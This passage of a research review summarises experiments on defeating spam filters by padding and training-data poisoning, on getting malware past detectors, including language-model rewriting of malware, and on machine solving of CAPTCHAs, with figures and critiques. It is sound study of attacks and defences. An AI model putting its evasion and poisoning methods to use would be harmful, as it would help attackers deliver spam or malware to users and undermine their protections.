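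Engineers can try to cut off the feedback instead. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, the programmer Jeff Atwood cited Graham-Cumming's experiment as his reason for welcoming a Windows update that made Outlook Express block images from strangers by default. Blocking images stops web bugs, but spammers can still send test messages to their own accounts. Lowd and Meek also considered a filter designed to sometimes give wrong results. An attacker could get around that by repeating each test, while ordinary users would get more misclassified mail.

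### What retraining does to the added words

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. To see why it works, suppose a tenth of all spam starts to include both "lunch" and "Thursday", recipients report it, and the engineer retrains the filter.

| Word | Share of legitimate mail | Share of spam before | Effect on score before | Share of spam after | Effect on score after |
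|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lunch | 4% | 0.4% | −2.30 | 10.4% | +0.95 |
| Thursday | 5% | 1% | −1.61 | 10.9% | +0.78 |

The padded email now scores 6.81, above the 5.08 it would have scored with no padding. But if "for" is treated as neutral, the spam probability of a friend's message reading "Free for lunch Thursday?" also rises, from 0.17 to 0.98, and Graham's filter blocks it.

Lowd and Meek tested retraining with 10,000 later Hotmail messages, half to retrain the filters and half to test them. They padded each spam with words from the active attacks until it got through or they had added 100 words. Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% or 87% less spam when it was padded, depending on the word list, and maximum entropy blocked over 99% less. After retraining, both filters blocked at least 99.8% as much spam as they had before the attack, with or without padding.

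That is a very good result, but the padding in the training and test messages came from the same list of 1,000 words. A real spammer could switch to a new list, as the simulated spammers did in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that engineers can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, but they did not test this.

### Scoring the parts of a message separately

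Retraining only starts to help once some padded spam has arrived. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam*, looked for a filter that would resist padding it had never seen. Their filter divides each email into parts, scores each one, and treats the email as spam if any part looks like spam. If *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that part *j* is spam, then

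$$P(\text{spam})=1-\prod_j(1-p_j)$$

The most successful way to divide an email was to sort its words into three groups, according to whether they had appeared mostly in spam, mostly in legitimate mail, or in both. In an invented example, the three groups in a padded email have spam probabilities of 0.95, 0.02 and 0.30. The email's spam probability is then 1 − 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.70, or 0.966. If the spammer adds so many innocent words that the 0.02 becomes zero, the result is still 0.965. In a filter that combines all the words into one score, those added words would keep lowering the total.

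Jorgensen and colleagues tested this on 36,674 emails from a public collection. They sorted the emails by date into eleven batches, trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next. They padded half of the spam in the test batches and set every filter's threshold so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam. This table shows the share of all spam that each filter caught.

| Filter | No padding | 500 words added to half of the spam |
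|---|---|---|
| Parts sorted by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Parts made by cutting the email in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

The last three are ordinary filters that score the whole email at once, and logistic regression is essentially the same as Lowd and Meek's maximum-entropy filter. Since half of the spam had no padding, naive Bayes must have missed nearly all of the padded half. The filters used only about a tenth of the added words, so a spammer with a fairly rough word list could have done this.

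The defence slightly lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking, from 98.6% to 96.3% for logistic regression. Its success depends heavily on how the filter divides the email. Cutting the email in half fails if the spammer scatters innocent words through the message, which reduced the share of spam caught from 67.3% to 50.6%. Ignoring innocent words completely would make padding useless, but a filter built that way caught at most about 76% of spam because it could no longer use evidence that an email was legitimate.

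Jorgensen and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew exactly which words each filter used and added all the innocent ones to every spam message. The ordinary filters then caught at most 6% of the spam. The filter that sorted words by type caught 74%, but with so many false positives that the researchers considered it defeated too.

Retraining on padded spam helped the ordinary filters here too. After training on spam with just 10 added words, logistic regression caught about 75% of the spam in the 500-word test, up from 57%. The sorting filter's catch rate fell slightly, to about 88%, but was still the highest.

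### Turning retraining against the filter

The lost lunch invitation was a side effect of spammers trying to get their own mail through, but an attacker can also make a filter block legitimate mail on purpose. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tried this on the same linguistics-list collection that Dalvi and colleagues used. They added 100 words to the body of every spam, drawn at random from the 1,000 most common words in English, and trained a naive Bayes filter on the result. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 85% to 67%, which means the filter blocked roughly 235 of the 2,412 legitimate messages, up from 87.

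The filter also caught every spam message. Spammers who poison filters this way get less of their own mail delivered, at least until people give up on filtering. Stern and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, because all the biggest spammers would have to take part, but each could do better by leaving out the common words while the others did the poisoning. They also expected the attack to work slowly on filters that had already learned from years of clean mail.

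In 2008, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, described an attack that needed no such cooperation. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, targeted SpamBayes, which gives each word *w* a score

$$P_S(w)=\frac{s(w)}{s(w)+h(w)}$$

where *s*(*w*) is the share of spam in the training data that contains the word and *h*(*w*) is the share of legitimate mail that does. A correction moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value. SpamBayes then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words into a number between 0 and 1. By default, it classifies a message as spam above 0.9 and as legitimate up to 0.15, and marks anything in between as unsure.

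The attacker sends emails that contain a whole dictionary, and the filter's owner correctly labels them as spam. Suppose the training data has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spams, and a certain word appears in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spams. Without the correction, the word's score is 0.09. After the filter retrains with 100 attack emails, it is 0.67. A rarer word, found in 5 legitimate messages and no spam, goes from 0 to 0.95. Most words appear in far fewer than 1% of messages, so attack emails that make up 1% of the training data can outweigh all the earlier evidence about them. The effect is greatest for rare words, and Graham's "Lisp" would stop working as a password if the attacker's word list included it.

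Nelson and colleagues started with 10,000 training messages for a spam filter, half of them spam, from a collection built around real email from the energy company Enron. They added 101 attack emails, each containing 90,000 words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, and the researchers judged that most people would gain nothing by continuing to use it. Attack emails built from an ordinary English dictionary did less damage because the dictionary lacked slang and common misspellings.

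The attack was larger than "1% of the training messages" suggests. At 2%, the attack emails contained six to seven times as many words as all 10,000 original messages. An administrator could notice emails that long quite easily. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that shorter emails would be harder to detect, but did not explore how short an attacker could make them.

The attack also depends on how the owner trains the filter. The researchers assumed that an organisation retrains SpamBayes periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the email its users receive. They let the attacker write the body of an email but not choose its headers, and they assumed that every attack email would be labelled as spam in the training data. This labelling restricts the attacker, because getting some of the emails labelled as legitimate would allow worse attacks. If the owner retrains only on the filter's mistakes,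 attack emails enter the training data only if they get past the current filter.

### Keeping one email out of the inbox

Nelson and colleagues' other attack targeted a single message. A company bidding for a contract might try to block a rival's bid by sending the customer spam that contains the names of the rival, its products and its staff. When the customer's filter retrains on that spam, those words make it more likely to mark the real bid as spam.

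The researchers used 5,000 training messages, 300 attack emails and 20 randomly chosen target emails. (The paper gives the 300 as 16% of the training messages, but it is 6%.) An attacker who could guess 30% of the words in the target changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets, and a well-informed attacker removed the target from the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack emails and half of the words guessed correctly, the rate was 32%. A verdict counts as changed if the filter labels the target either "unsure" or spam, which is reasonable if the user's email program puts unsure messages in a folder the user seldom opens.

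Twenty targets is a small sample. Three hundred emails is a lot to send to one customer, but this attacker doesn't need to sell anything or reach millions of people, so the economics that discourage ordinary spammers from poisoning hardly apply.

### Two defences against poisoning

Nelson and colleagues call their first defence Reject On Negative Impact. Before adding a new email to the training data, the filter's owner trains small trial filters with and without that email and compares how many mistakes they make.

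1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from mail already in the collection.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the 20 plus the new email.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five random draws, and reject the new email if the average harm is large.

The researchers tested this defence on several kinds of dictionary email and on 120 ordinary spams. It rejected every dictionary email and none of the ordinary spam. Each dictionary email made the trial filters misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, compared with 4.4 for the most harmful ordinary spam. That gap is fairly narrow, and an attacker who sent shorter lists might avoid rejection. The owner also has to train ten small filters for every candidate email. The defence failed completely against the attack on a chosen email,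 because that attack harms a message that hasn't arrived yet and the test messages all come from old mail.

Their other defence leaves the poisoned emails in the training data and moves the thresholds. If poisoning raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, spam may still score higher, and a higher threshold could separate them. The owner trains the filter on half of the data and uses the other half to choose new thresholds. In the experiment, the filter stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack emails were only 1% of the training data, so the user would have to sort through the spam by hand.

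### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Graham-Cumming asked in 2006 whether poisoning of Bayesian filters really existed. By poisoning he meant both adding words to spam to evade a filter and corrupting the filter's training data. He noticed that companies' answers matched what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose filters were not Bayesian, claimed that poisoning worked, while Process Software, whose filter was Bayesian, said it had little effect. After reviewing the published experiments, he concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

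He also ran an experiment that fits the description well. He flooded a filter with spams that each contained one made-up word, to dilute the evidence attached to real spam words. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spams delivered, and the filter became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail in the process.

Five months later he helped to publish an attack that took much less effort. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) exploited POPFile's practice of counting every repetition of a word. A word only slightly associated with legitimate email could outweigh everything else in a message if it appeared often enough. From the word counts of long-time users, they estimated that a common word chosen at random would work 50% to 80% of the time. Users who then corrected the filter would poison it themselves. In a demonstration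 with words chosen to match a particular legitimate email, correcting the filter on three spams was enough to make POPFile block that email. The weakness was easy to fix, for example by limiting how many times a word can count in one message.

Real mail provided some evidence that padding was not working. Graham (2003) wrote in *So Far, So Good* that spammers were already adding innocent words and that his personal filter still caught over 99.7% of the spam he received.

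The experiments mostly tested filters that judge an email entirely or almost entirely by its text. In a 2004 talk, *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming listed the methods he thought caught spam best: blacklists of senders, checks on the websites that a message links to, checksums that let different sites recognise the same mailing, and adaptive filters. Only adaptive filters resemble what the researchers attacked.

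*Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, by Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, shows how much the other methods can matter. The researchers took 100 real spams from May 2007, removed every header except the subject line, and used software to replace suspicious words with more innocent synonyms. In some cases they also disguised letters. The table shows how many of the 100 each filter missed.

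| Filter | Original wording | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| DSPAM | 25 | 56 |
| SpamAssassin | 25 | 32 |
| Gmail | 15 | 23 |

DSPAM relies mainly on word statistics, and its misses more than doubled. SpamAssassin's word statistics were also fooled, but they can add at most 3.5 points to a message's total, and blocking it takes 5. A link to a blocklisted website sometimes added more than 10 points, enough to block the email however legitimate the rest of it looked.

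A filter that many people share is easier to probe than a personal one, but harder to poison because the attacker's messages are a smaller part of the training data. One percent of Nelson and colleagues' collection was 101 emails, but one percent of a collection the size of Lowd and Meek's would be about 5,000. Thousands of people may also report a new mailing within hours of receiving it, and none of these experiments measured how quickly a filter could learn from those reports. Attackers can file reports too, and large mail providers have described attempts to poison their filters.

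## Experiments on evading malware detectors

A spammer can add a word like "lunch" to an email without weakening the sales pitch, but a malware author who changes the wrong part of a file gets a program that no longer runs. This makes evasion harder, and it also makes some experiments harder to interpret, because the researchers never checked whether the altered malware still worked.

### Three ways of examining a file

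The oldest method searches files for signatures, which are patterns analysts have extracted from known malicious files, such as a particular run of bytes. Cohen's imaginary detector, which looked for 1234567 in a program's first line, worked this way. Static analysis examines more of the file without running it, including which permissions an app requests and which system functions it can call. Behavioural analysis runs the file in a controlled setting called a sandbox and records what it does to other files, to system settings and over the network.

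Malware authors weaken the first two methods by obfuscating their code, which makes it harder to read without changing what it does. A signature fails if the part it covers has changed, and static analysis fails if the telltale text or function names no longer appear in the file.

Polymorphic malware automates this. Each copy typically encrypts most of the program with a different key and carries a short routine that decrypts it when the file runs. The encrypted part looks random, so static analysis can learn very little from it. But every copy decrypts to the same program in memory, so a detector can run the file in a sandbox and then look for a signature. Metamorphic malware avoids this by rewriting its own instructions in each copy, so that no two copies match even in memory.

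Behavioural analysis works best against all three, because every copy still has to do the same harmful thing. But it covers only what a program does while someone is watching. A program may stay harmless in the sandbox, or hide its harmful actions among many innocent ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, describe an experiment in which researchers inserted do-nothing system calls into malicious programs. The altered programs got past several detectors trained on sequences of calls.

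Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) write in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that signatures were good enough while attacks were few and simple. Once attackers began to vary each copy slightly, engineers added learned detectors, which can recognise variants that no analyst has catalogued. Signatures still filter out most known malware quickly, and the learned detector checks the rest.

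### Changing a file without breaking it

Much of the research on fooling learned detectors began with images. An attacker can shift the colour of every pixel by an amount too small to notice, and the software may then mistake one object for another. A program can't be adjusted gradually in this way. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) gives the example of CreateFile, a Windows function. A program either calls it or doesn't, so an attacker can't change that feature by 0.05 as they could a pixel value.

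The parts of a program also depend on each other. If an attacker deletes a permission that an Android app's code still needs, the app produces an error. Many of the attacks that Li and colleagues survey therefore only add things to the file.

An attacker who knows how a detector scores files can calculate which features would pass, but there may be no working program with those features. Some experiments calculate the features without building a file that has them. In an early test of a PDF detector, for instance, researchers replaced the features of malicious documents with the average values for harmless ones, and did not consider whether a document with those values could still carry out an attack. Such a test can reveal a weakness in the scoring rule, but it doesn't show that an attacker could exploit it.

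Malware authors have more freedom in one respect than people who alter images. Users don't look at a program's code before opening it, so attackers can make changes as large as they like. Li and colleagues point out that this casts doubt on studies of small changes, including most work on detectors with mathematical guarantees.

### Attack and defence around three detectors

Li and colleagues trace several series of published attacks and defences, two of which began with PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDFs. In the first, attackers who knew some of PDFrate's features trained a substitute detector and added content to malicious PDFs until the substitute classified them as harmless. Many of these PDFs also evaded PDFrate.

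PDFrate's designers responded with a group of varied classifiers that vote on each document. The detector passes the document if fewer than a quarter vote "malicious" and blocks it if more than three quarters do. Anything in between is classed as uncertain, and somebody has to check it, much like the messages in SpamBayes's "unsure" folder.

The next attack in the series, called reverse mimicry, starts with a harmless document and hides a small malicious payload in it. The reply was a detector that works out what a document's scripts would do and blocks any that call a vulnerable function or do something potentially malicious or unknown. (This order is partly the survey's reconstruction. Reverse mimicry was published before the attack that the voting system answered, and Li and colleagues also list it among the attacks that the voting system helps against.)

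The second series began with a program that altered malicious PDFs at random, checked that they were still malicious, kept the versions with the best scores and altered those again. One group of researchers countered the program by lowering the threshold for blocking and limiting queries. They then beat their own defence with a search that needed fewer queries. Another group restricted the detector to features that malicious documents cannot easily do without, and Li and colleagues report no successful attack on that version.

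Drebin, an Android malware detector, adds up weighted features much as a linear spam filter adds up words. Researchers who had attacked Drebin through its most heavily weighted features proposed limiting how much any one feature can lower the score. Suppose an app scores 2.5 and the detector blocks anything above 2. Without a limit, adding one harmless feature with a weight of −0.8 would get the app through. If no feature could lower the score by more than 0.2, the attacker would need at least three. The limit addresses the same weakness that made Lowd and Meek's maximum-entropy spam filter easy to beat once attackers had feedback.

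Two later attacks got past the limit. One used a random search like the one against PDFrate, and its inventors responded by training the detector on half of their altered apps. The other transplanted pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. In principle, a monotonic detector would stop this second attack, because adding a feature to a file can never lower the file's score. But such a detector has to ignore any feature typical of harmless files that an attacker could add. The same restriction made Jorgensen and colleagues' spam filter miss much more spam.

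The third detector was a neural network that examined Android apps. An attacker with a copy of a network can calculate which changes to the input would lower the score fastest, and researchers working on Windows files devised four attacks based on this. They also trained a network on files altered by such an attack, a method called adversarial training, and found that a network hardened against one attack might still fail against others. A later group, working on Android apps, beat this defence with a mixture of attacks and then trained a network on the mixture. The new network resisted a broad range of attacks, but not other mixtures or attacks that imitated harmless apps.

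None of these contests had ended for good when Li and colleagues wrote. They describe the false positive rate as high for the PDF detector that analyses scripts and for the latest defences of Drebin, but give no figures. Their account of the contests does not mention a high rate for the other defences, although lowering a threshold must block more harmless files. Without false positive figures, it is hard to say whether the defenders got better at telling malware from harmless files or just blocked more of both.

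In several rounds, the same researchers wrote both the attack and the defence, so which side seems ahead depends partly on whether they stopped after an attack or a defence.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

All of these detectors need a fair test of their ordinary accuracy. Researchers often shuffle several years of files, train on most of them and test on the rest. Because malware comes in families of similar programs, the training data then probably contains a relative of nearly every malicious test file, sometimes one that didn't exist when the test file first appeared.

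Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters. They took 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested Drebin and another detector, MaMaDroid. Their measure was the F<sub>1</sub> score:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*P* is precision, the share of blocked apps that are malicious, and *R* is recall, the share of malicious apps that the detector blocks.

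| How the researchers divided the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| All three years shuffled together | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. If precision and recall were equal, Drebin's fall from 0.91 to 0.58 would mean it missed 42% of malicious apps instead of 9%. In the third row, a detector can score well by recognising an app's age, because new Android functions appear only in newer apps.

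A high proportion of malware in the test can hide the problem. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, Drebin scored 0.98 with shuffled apps and 0.94 in the proper order, and MaMaDroid scored 0.97 and 0.96. A program that blocked every app would score 0.95 on the same test, but only 0.18 if a realistic 10% of the apps were malicious.

Correcting the test also changed which detector scored best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score, up to 0.99, on a collection that was 86% malware. In the corrected test, a neural network using Drebin's features did best over the two test years, with an average monthly score of 0.64, although Drebin itself did better for the first few months.

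Pendlebury and colleagues never updated the detectors in this test, so it shows how quickly a detector gets worse without updates. A company would retrain its detector, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, reports that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. The decline is also weak evidence about co-adaptation. Research groups built Drebin and MaMaDroid, and few malware authors had any reason to study them, so most of the decline is probably ordinary drift.

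The test may still have been too easy. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and harmless if none did, so malware that no engine had caught would count as harmless. They left out the apps in between, which made up about 13% of the archive they drew on.

### Training the attacker and the detector against each other

Biggio and colleagues distinguish a reactive arms race, in which engineers wait for an attack and then respond, from a proactive one, in which they simulate attacks before releasing the detector. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, tried the proactive approach over several rounds. They describe it as an optimisation problem with two levels:

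$$\min_{\theta}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^*),y_i\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\delta_i^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S(x_i)}L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

Here *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the detector with settings *θ*, *x<sub>i</sub>* is a file, *y<sub>i</sub>* is its correct label and *S*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the set of changes that leave the file working. On the right, the attacker looks for the change δ that best gets the file past the current detector, with success measured by *L*<sub>atk</sub>. On the left, the engineer looks for the settings that minimize the detector's errors, measured by *L*, after the attacker's changes.

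Solving this exactly is impractical, so the researchers took turns:

1. They trained a detector on unmodified Windows files.
2. An attack program called MAB-malware altered the malicious training files, learning by trial and error which kinds of change worked.
3. They retrained the detector on the original files plus every successful altered file from all the rounds so far.
4. They repeated the second and third steps until the attack program found nothing new.

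They did this separately for three malware families, using 250 malicious and 250 harmless files for each. They compared the final detector with the one from the first step and one retrained only once. The table shows the share of malicious test files that got past each detector.

| Family | No retraining | One round of retraining | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
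| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

A single round was almost useless for DCRat. The attack program successfully altered all 155 malicious training files in each of the first three rounds, but none after that. Precision on unmodified files stayed at 1.00 for Mokes and DCRat and rose from 0.92 to 0.98 for Strab.

Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game between a spammer and a filter never settled, because the filter lost the ability to detect old tricks once the spammer stopped using them. Jurečková and colleagues kept every earlier attack in the training data, which may be why their contest settled.

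They describe the result as "near-total immunity", which is too strong. The percentages imply only about 50 malicious test files per family, so 1.89% is probably one file out of 53. Even when no file out of 50 gets through, the true evasion rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. They also report that successful evasions of the Strab detector took 3,118 queries on average, up from 31, but the higher figure seems to come from that one file.

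More importantly, they used the same attack program for training and testing. The test files were new, but they had been altered in ways the detector was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would resist an unfamiliar attack. The earlier neural networks suggest that it might not. The detector may also have learned to recognise traces that MAB-malware leaves in a file, as Lowd and Meek's retrained filters learned to recognise padding from a fixed word list. The program altered only malware, so any trace it left was a sure sign of malware in this experiment. Some legitimate software might carry similar traces, and the detector could block it.

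### Variants written by a language model

Attackers can also use language models to alter malware. In *LLMalMorph* (2025), a language model rewrote parts of ten Windows malware programs, producing 618 variants. The researchers submitted the variants to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, most of which rely on signatures and static analysis.

Fewer engines flagged the variant than the original in 449 cases (73%). For the program with the largest drop, the average share of engines that flagged it fell from 72% to 41%. For several more complex programs, the share fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, and for one it hardly changed. A variant that 60% of engines flag would get past some products, but most would still detect it.

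Many of the less-detected variants had stopped working properly. The researchers compared each variant's system calls with those of the original and judged that, depending on the program, between 20% and 86% of these variants still did the same job. People also spent nearly 14 hours repairing the model's code.

The researchers also tested three learned detectors, with thresholds set to block only 0.1% of harmless files. Two of them missed all ten original programs, before the language model had changed anything, and the third caught four. Whether variants of those four evaded the third detector depended heavily on the rewriting method. No variants got through for 15 of the 24 combinations of program and method, but 91% did for one combination. These figures include variants that no longer worked. Ten programs are too few to rate the detectors, but the results show that a detector can miss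 a lot of malware when its threshold allows very few false positives.

### Unlimited trials

Most of these experiments let the attacker try as often as necessary. Of the 23 defences that Li and colleagues list, only one limits the number of queries. An attack that needs 3,000 attempts therefore counts as a success in the laboratory, even if a company could have noticed it after 50.

Rashid and Such built a defence that tries to detect when somebody is testing one altered version of a file after another against a malware detector. It keeps a history of submitted files and looks for signs such as unusual similarities between them. It pools submissions from all users, because an attacker can open many accounts. In their tests on Android and Windows malware, it reduced the evasion rate of such attacks by more than 80%. They also report that an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked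 could not achieve significant evasion.

This only works if the detector runs on a server that the company controls. If malware authors buy the product and test files against it privately, the company never receives the failed attempts, and it may get its first copy of the finished file from a victim.

The damage the file does then depends on how quickly the company sends out an update and how quickly the attacker produces another version. None of these experiments measured both speeds. Pendlebury and colleagues left their detectors unchanged for two years, while Jurečková and colleagues retrained theirs after every round, before any altered file had reached a victim.

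## Experiments comparing people and machines on CAPTCHAs

Spam filters and malware detectors have to classify whatever arrives, but a website that uses CAPTCHAs sets its own questions. It can make them harder whenever programs improve, as long as people can still answer them. Experiments on CAPTCHAs therefore need to test both people and programs, but the early experiments mostly tested programs.

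### Reading whole words

In 2003, Yahoo was using EZ-Gimpy, a CAPTCHA that showed one distorted English word on a cluttered background, to keep bots from opening thousands of email accounts. In *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*, Mori and Malik described a program that identified the word in 176 of 191 test images, or 92%. They also tried a harder test, Gimpy, which overlaid ten words in pairs and asked for any three. Single letters cut out of those images were nearly impossible to read, so the program compared the shapes of whole words with a dictionary of 411 words. It named three correct words in a third of 24 images.

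The dictionaries helped a great deal, because EZ-Gimpy took its answers from a list of 561 words and the program only had to choose among them. A year later, Moy reported success rates of 99% on EZ-Gimpy and 78% on Gimpy-r, a variant that showed four letters, in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*.

### Finding the letters

A program doesn't have to be nearly that good to be useful to a spammer. Chellapilla and Simard, in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, proposed that people should solve a CAPTCHA more than 80% of the time and programs less than 0.01% of the time. The second figure is so low because a program's failed attempts cost the spammer almost nothing compared with paying a person to do the work. EZ-Gimpy fails that standard even against a program that can't read the image, since a random guess from its word list would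 be right about once in 600 tries, or 0.17% of the time.

Chellapilla and Simard, who worked at Microsoft, attacked six CAPTCHAs from well-known websites without using any word lists. Their programs first worked out where each character was (segmentation) and then used a neural network to identify it (recognition). If *s* is the chance of locating all the characters, *r* the chance of reading each one correctly and *n* the number of characters, then

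$$P(\text{solved})=s\,r^{\,n}$$

The last column of this table applies the same formula to a program that always finds the characters, so that *s* is 1.

| CAPTCHA | Found all characters | Read each character | Average length | Solved | Solved if *s* were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% | 75% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% | 50% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% | 78% |
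| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% | 61% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% | 30% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% | 48% |

Chellapilla and Simard blamed segmentation for most of the failures. Misread characters did more harm on Mailblocks and Register.com, but segmentation clearly caused most of the failures on the two hardest tests. Google's letters were about as easy to read as those in the other tests, but they were hard to find because they touched each other and followed a curved line.

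Microsoft researchers then tested whether people could read distorted single letters better than machines. Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005), in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, showed isolated characters to 44 employees of a large software company and to a neural network. They tried seven kinds of distortion and clutter, each at several strengths, and the network matched or beat the people on all seven. When small ripples bent the strokes of the letters, people did poorly at the two highest of four strengths, while the network still read over 96% correctly at the highest. Both eventually failed when thick lines were drawn across the letters, but people lost more accuracy.

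The network had trained on 90,000 characters with the same distortions, and the employees had no comparable practice. This imbalance also exists on websites, where an attacker can train a program for weeks but the owner can't train the visitors. The comparison was therefore realistic, though unfair as a test of eyesight. Because distortion now hindered mainly people, Chellapilla and colleagues advised designers to rely on segmentation instead. Microsoft had already begun using a CAPTCHA with stray arcs that a program could mistake for parts of letters.

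### Separating and reading together

Over the next few years, designers crowded letters together or drew lines through them. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, tested 15 CAPTCHAs from popular websites with a program called Decaptcha, using at least 1,000 unseen puzzles for each. They considered the 0.01% target too ambitious and counted a CAPTCHA as broken if the program solved 1% of its puzzles. Decaptcha broke 13 of the 15 and solved at least half of the puzzles from five of those. Some of the crowded designs failed because every puzzle had the same number of letters, which let the program guess where to separate them. Decaptcha did not break Google's CAPTCHA or reCAPTCHA, a service that supplied puzzles to many other sites.

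The paper recommended varying the number and size of the letters. Bursztein and colleagues now warn on its web page that this advice is obsolete.

It became obsolete when a program no longer had to find the letters before reading them. In the two-step method, a wrong cut meant that the recogniser was never given the right letter. Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, in *The End is Nigh*, had their program list many possible cuts, score each resulting piece by how closely it resembled a known letter, and choose the set of pieces with the best total score. A cut through the middle of an "m" might leave something like an "n", but the leftover stroke would match nothing and lower the total. Without any adjustment between schemes, the program solved some puzzles from every CAPTCHA scheme they tried, from 5% of Yahoo's to 55% of the latest ones from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Baidu had recently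 redesigned its letters as hollow outlines, which made them easier for the program than the old ones, of which it had solved 39%.

The general program was not always the most accurate. A program tailored to reCAPTCHA's 2011 puzzles had solved 40% of them, compared with 23% for the general one. (The abstract of *The End is Nigh* gives 33% for the general program, which doesn't match the paper's results.) But the general program also solved 51% of CNN's CAPTCHAs, which the tailored program couldn't solve.

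Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), a team at Google, wanted to read house numbers in street photographs. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they trained a single network to read the whole number from an image's pixels, with no separate stage for finding the digits. The same approach was 99.8% accurate on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text. Members of Google's reCAPTCHA team co-wrote the paper, so the company was publishing evidence against its own product. Few attackers could have matched Google's data, which included tens of millions of labelled street numbers, but the result showed that computers could read crowded letters.

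### How well people do

The largest early study of people's performance was *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues, 2010). It covered 13 image CAPTCHAs and 8 audio ones, which websites offer to visitors who can't see the puzzle. The researchers collected more than 318,000 answers from a paid solving service and from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

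The researchers had copied the puzzles from websites and didn't know the right answers, so they gave each puzzle to three people. They counted all three answers as correct if all three matched, two if only two matched, and one if all three differed. On this "optimistic" measure, the Mechanical Turk workers solved 87% of image puzzles, taking 9.8 seconds on average, and 52% of audio puzzles, taking 28.4 seconds.

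The study may have underestimated how often people solve image CAPTCHAs. It estimated a success rate of 93%, while eBay's records for 14 million puzzles in one week of 2009 show 98.5%. eBay visitors could ask for a new puzzle if the first looked too hard, which probably explains some of the difference.

A person who fails has to try again, so the expected time to get through is the time per puzzle divided by the chance of solving it. For the image test at Mail.ru, a Russian email provider, that is 12.8 ÷ 0.70, or 18 seconds. For Google's audio test it is 35.2 ÷ 0.35, or 101 seconds. The 35% figure overstates how often people solved the audio test, since the method of counting gives 33% even when no two people agree. The workers had no instructions about what to listen for, which must have lowered their accuracy. About half of the workers given audio puzzles abandoned them.

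This table sets people's estimated scores beside those of the two programs. The puzzles came from different collections, so the comparison is rough.

| CAPTCHA | People | Decaptcha, finding letters first | Finding and reading letters together |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | 93% | 43% | 51% |
| Baidu (2011 version) | 93% | 5% | 39% |
| Yahoo | 88% | not tested | 5% |
| reCAPTCHA (2011 version) | 75% | not solved | 23% |

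People were still far ahead on all four. The CAPTCHA that was hardest for Decaptcha was also the hardest for people.

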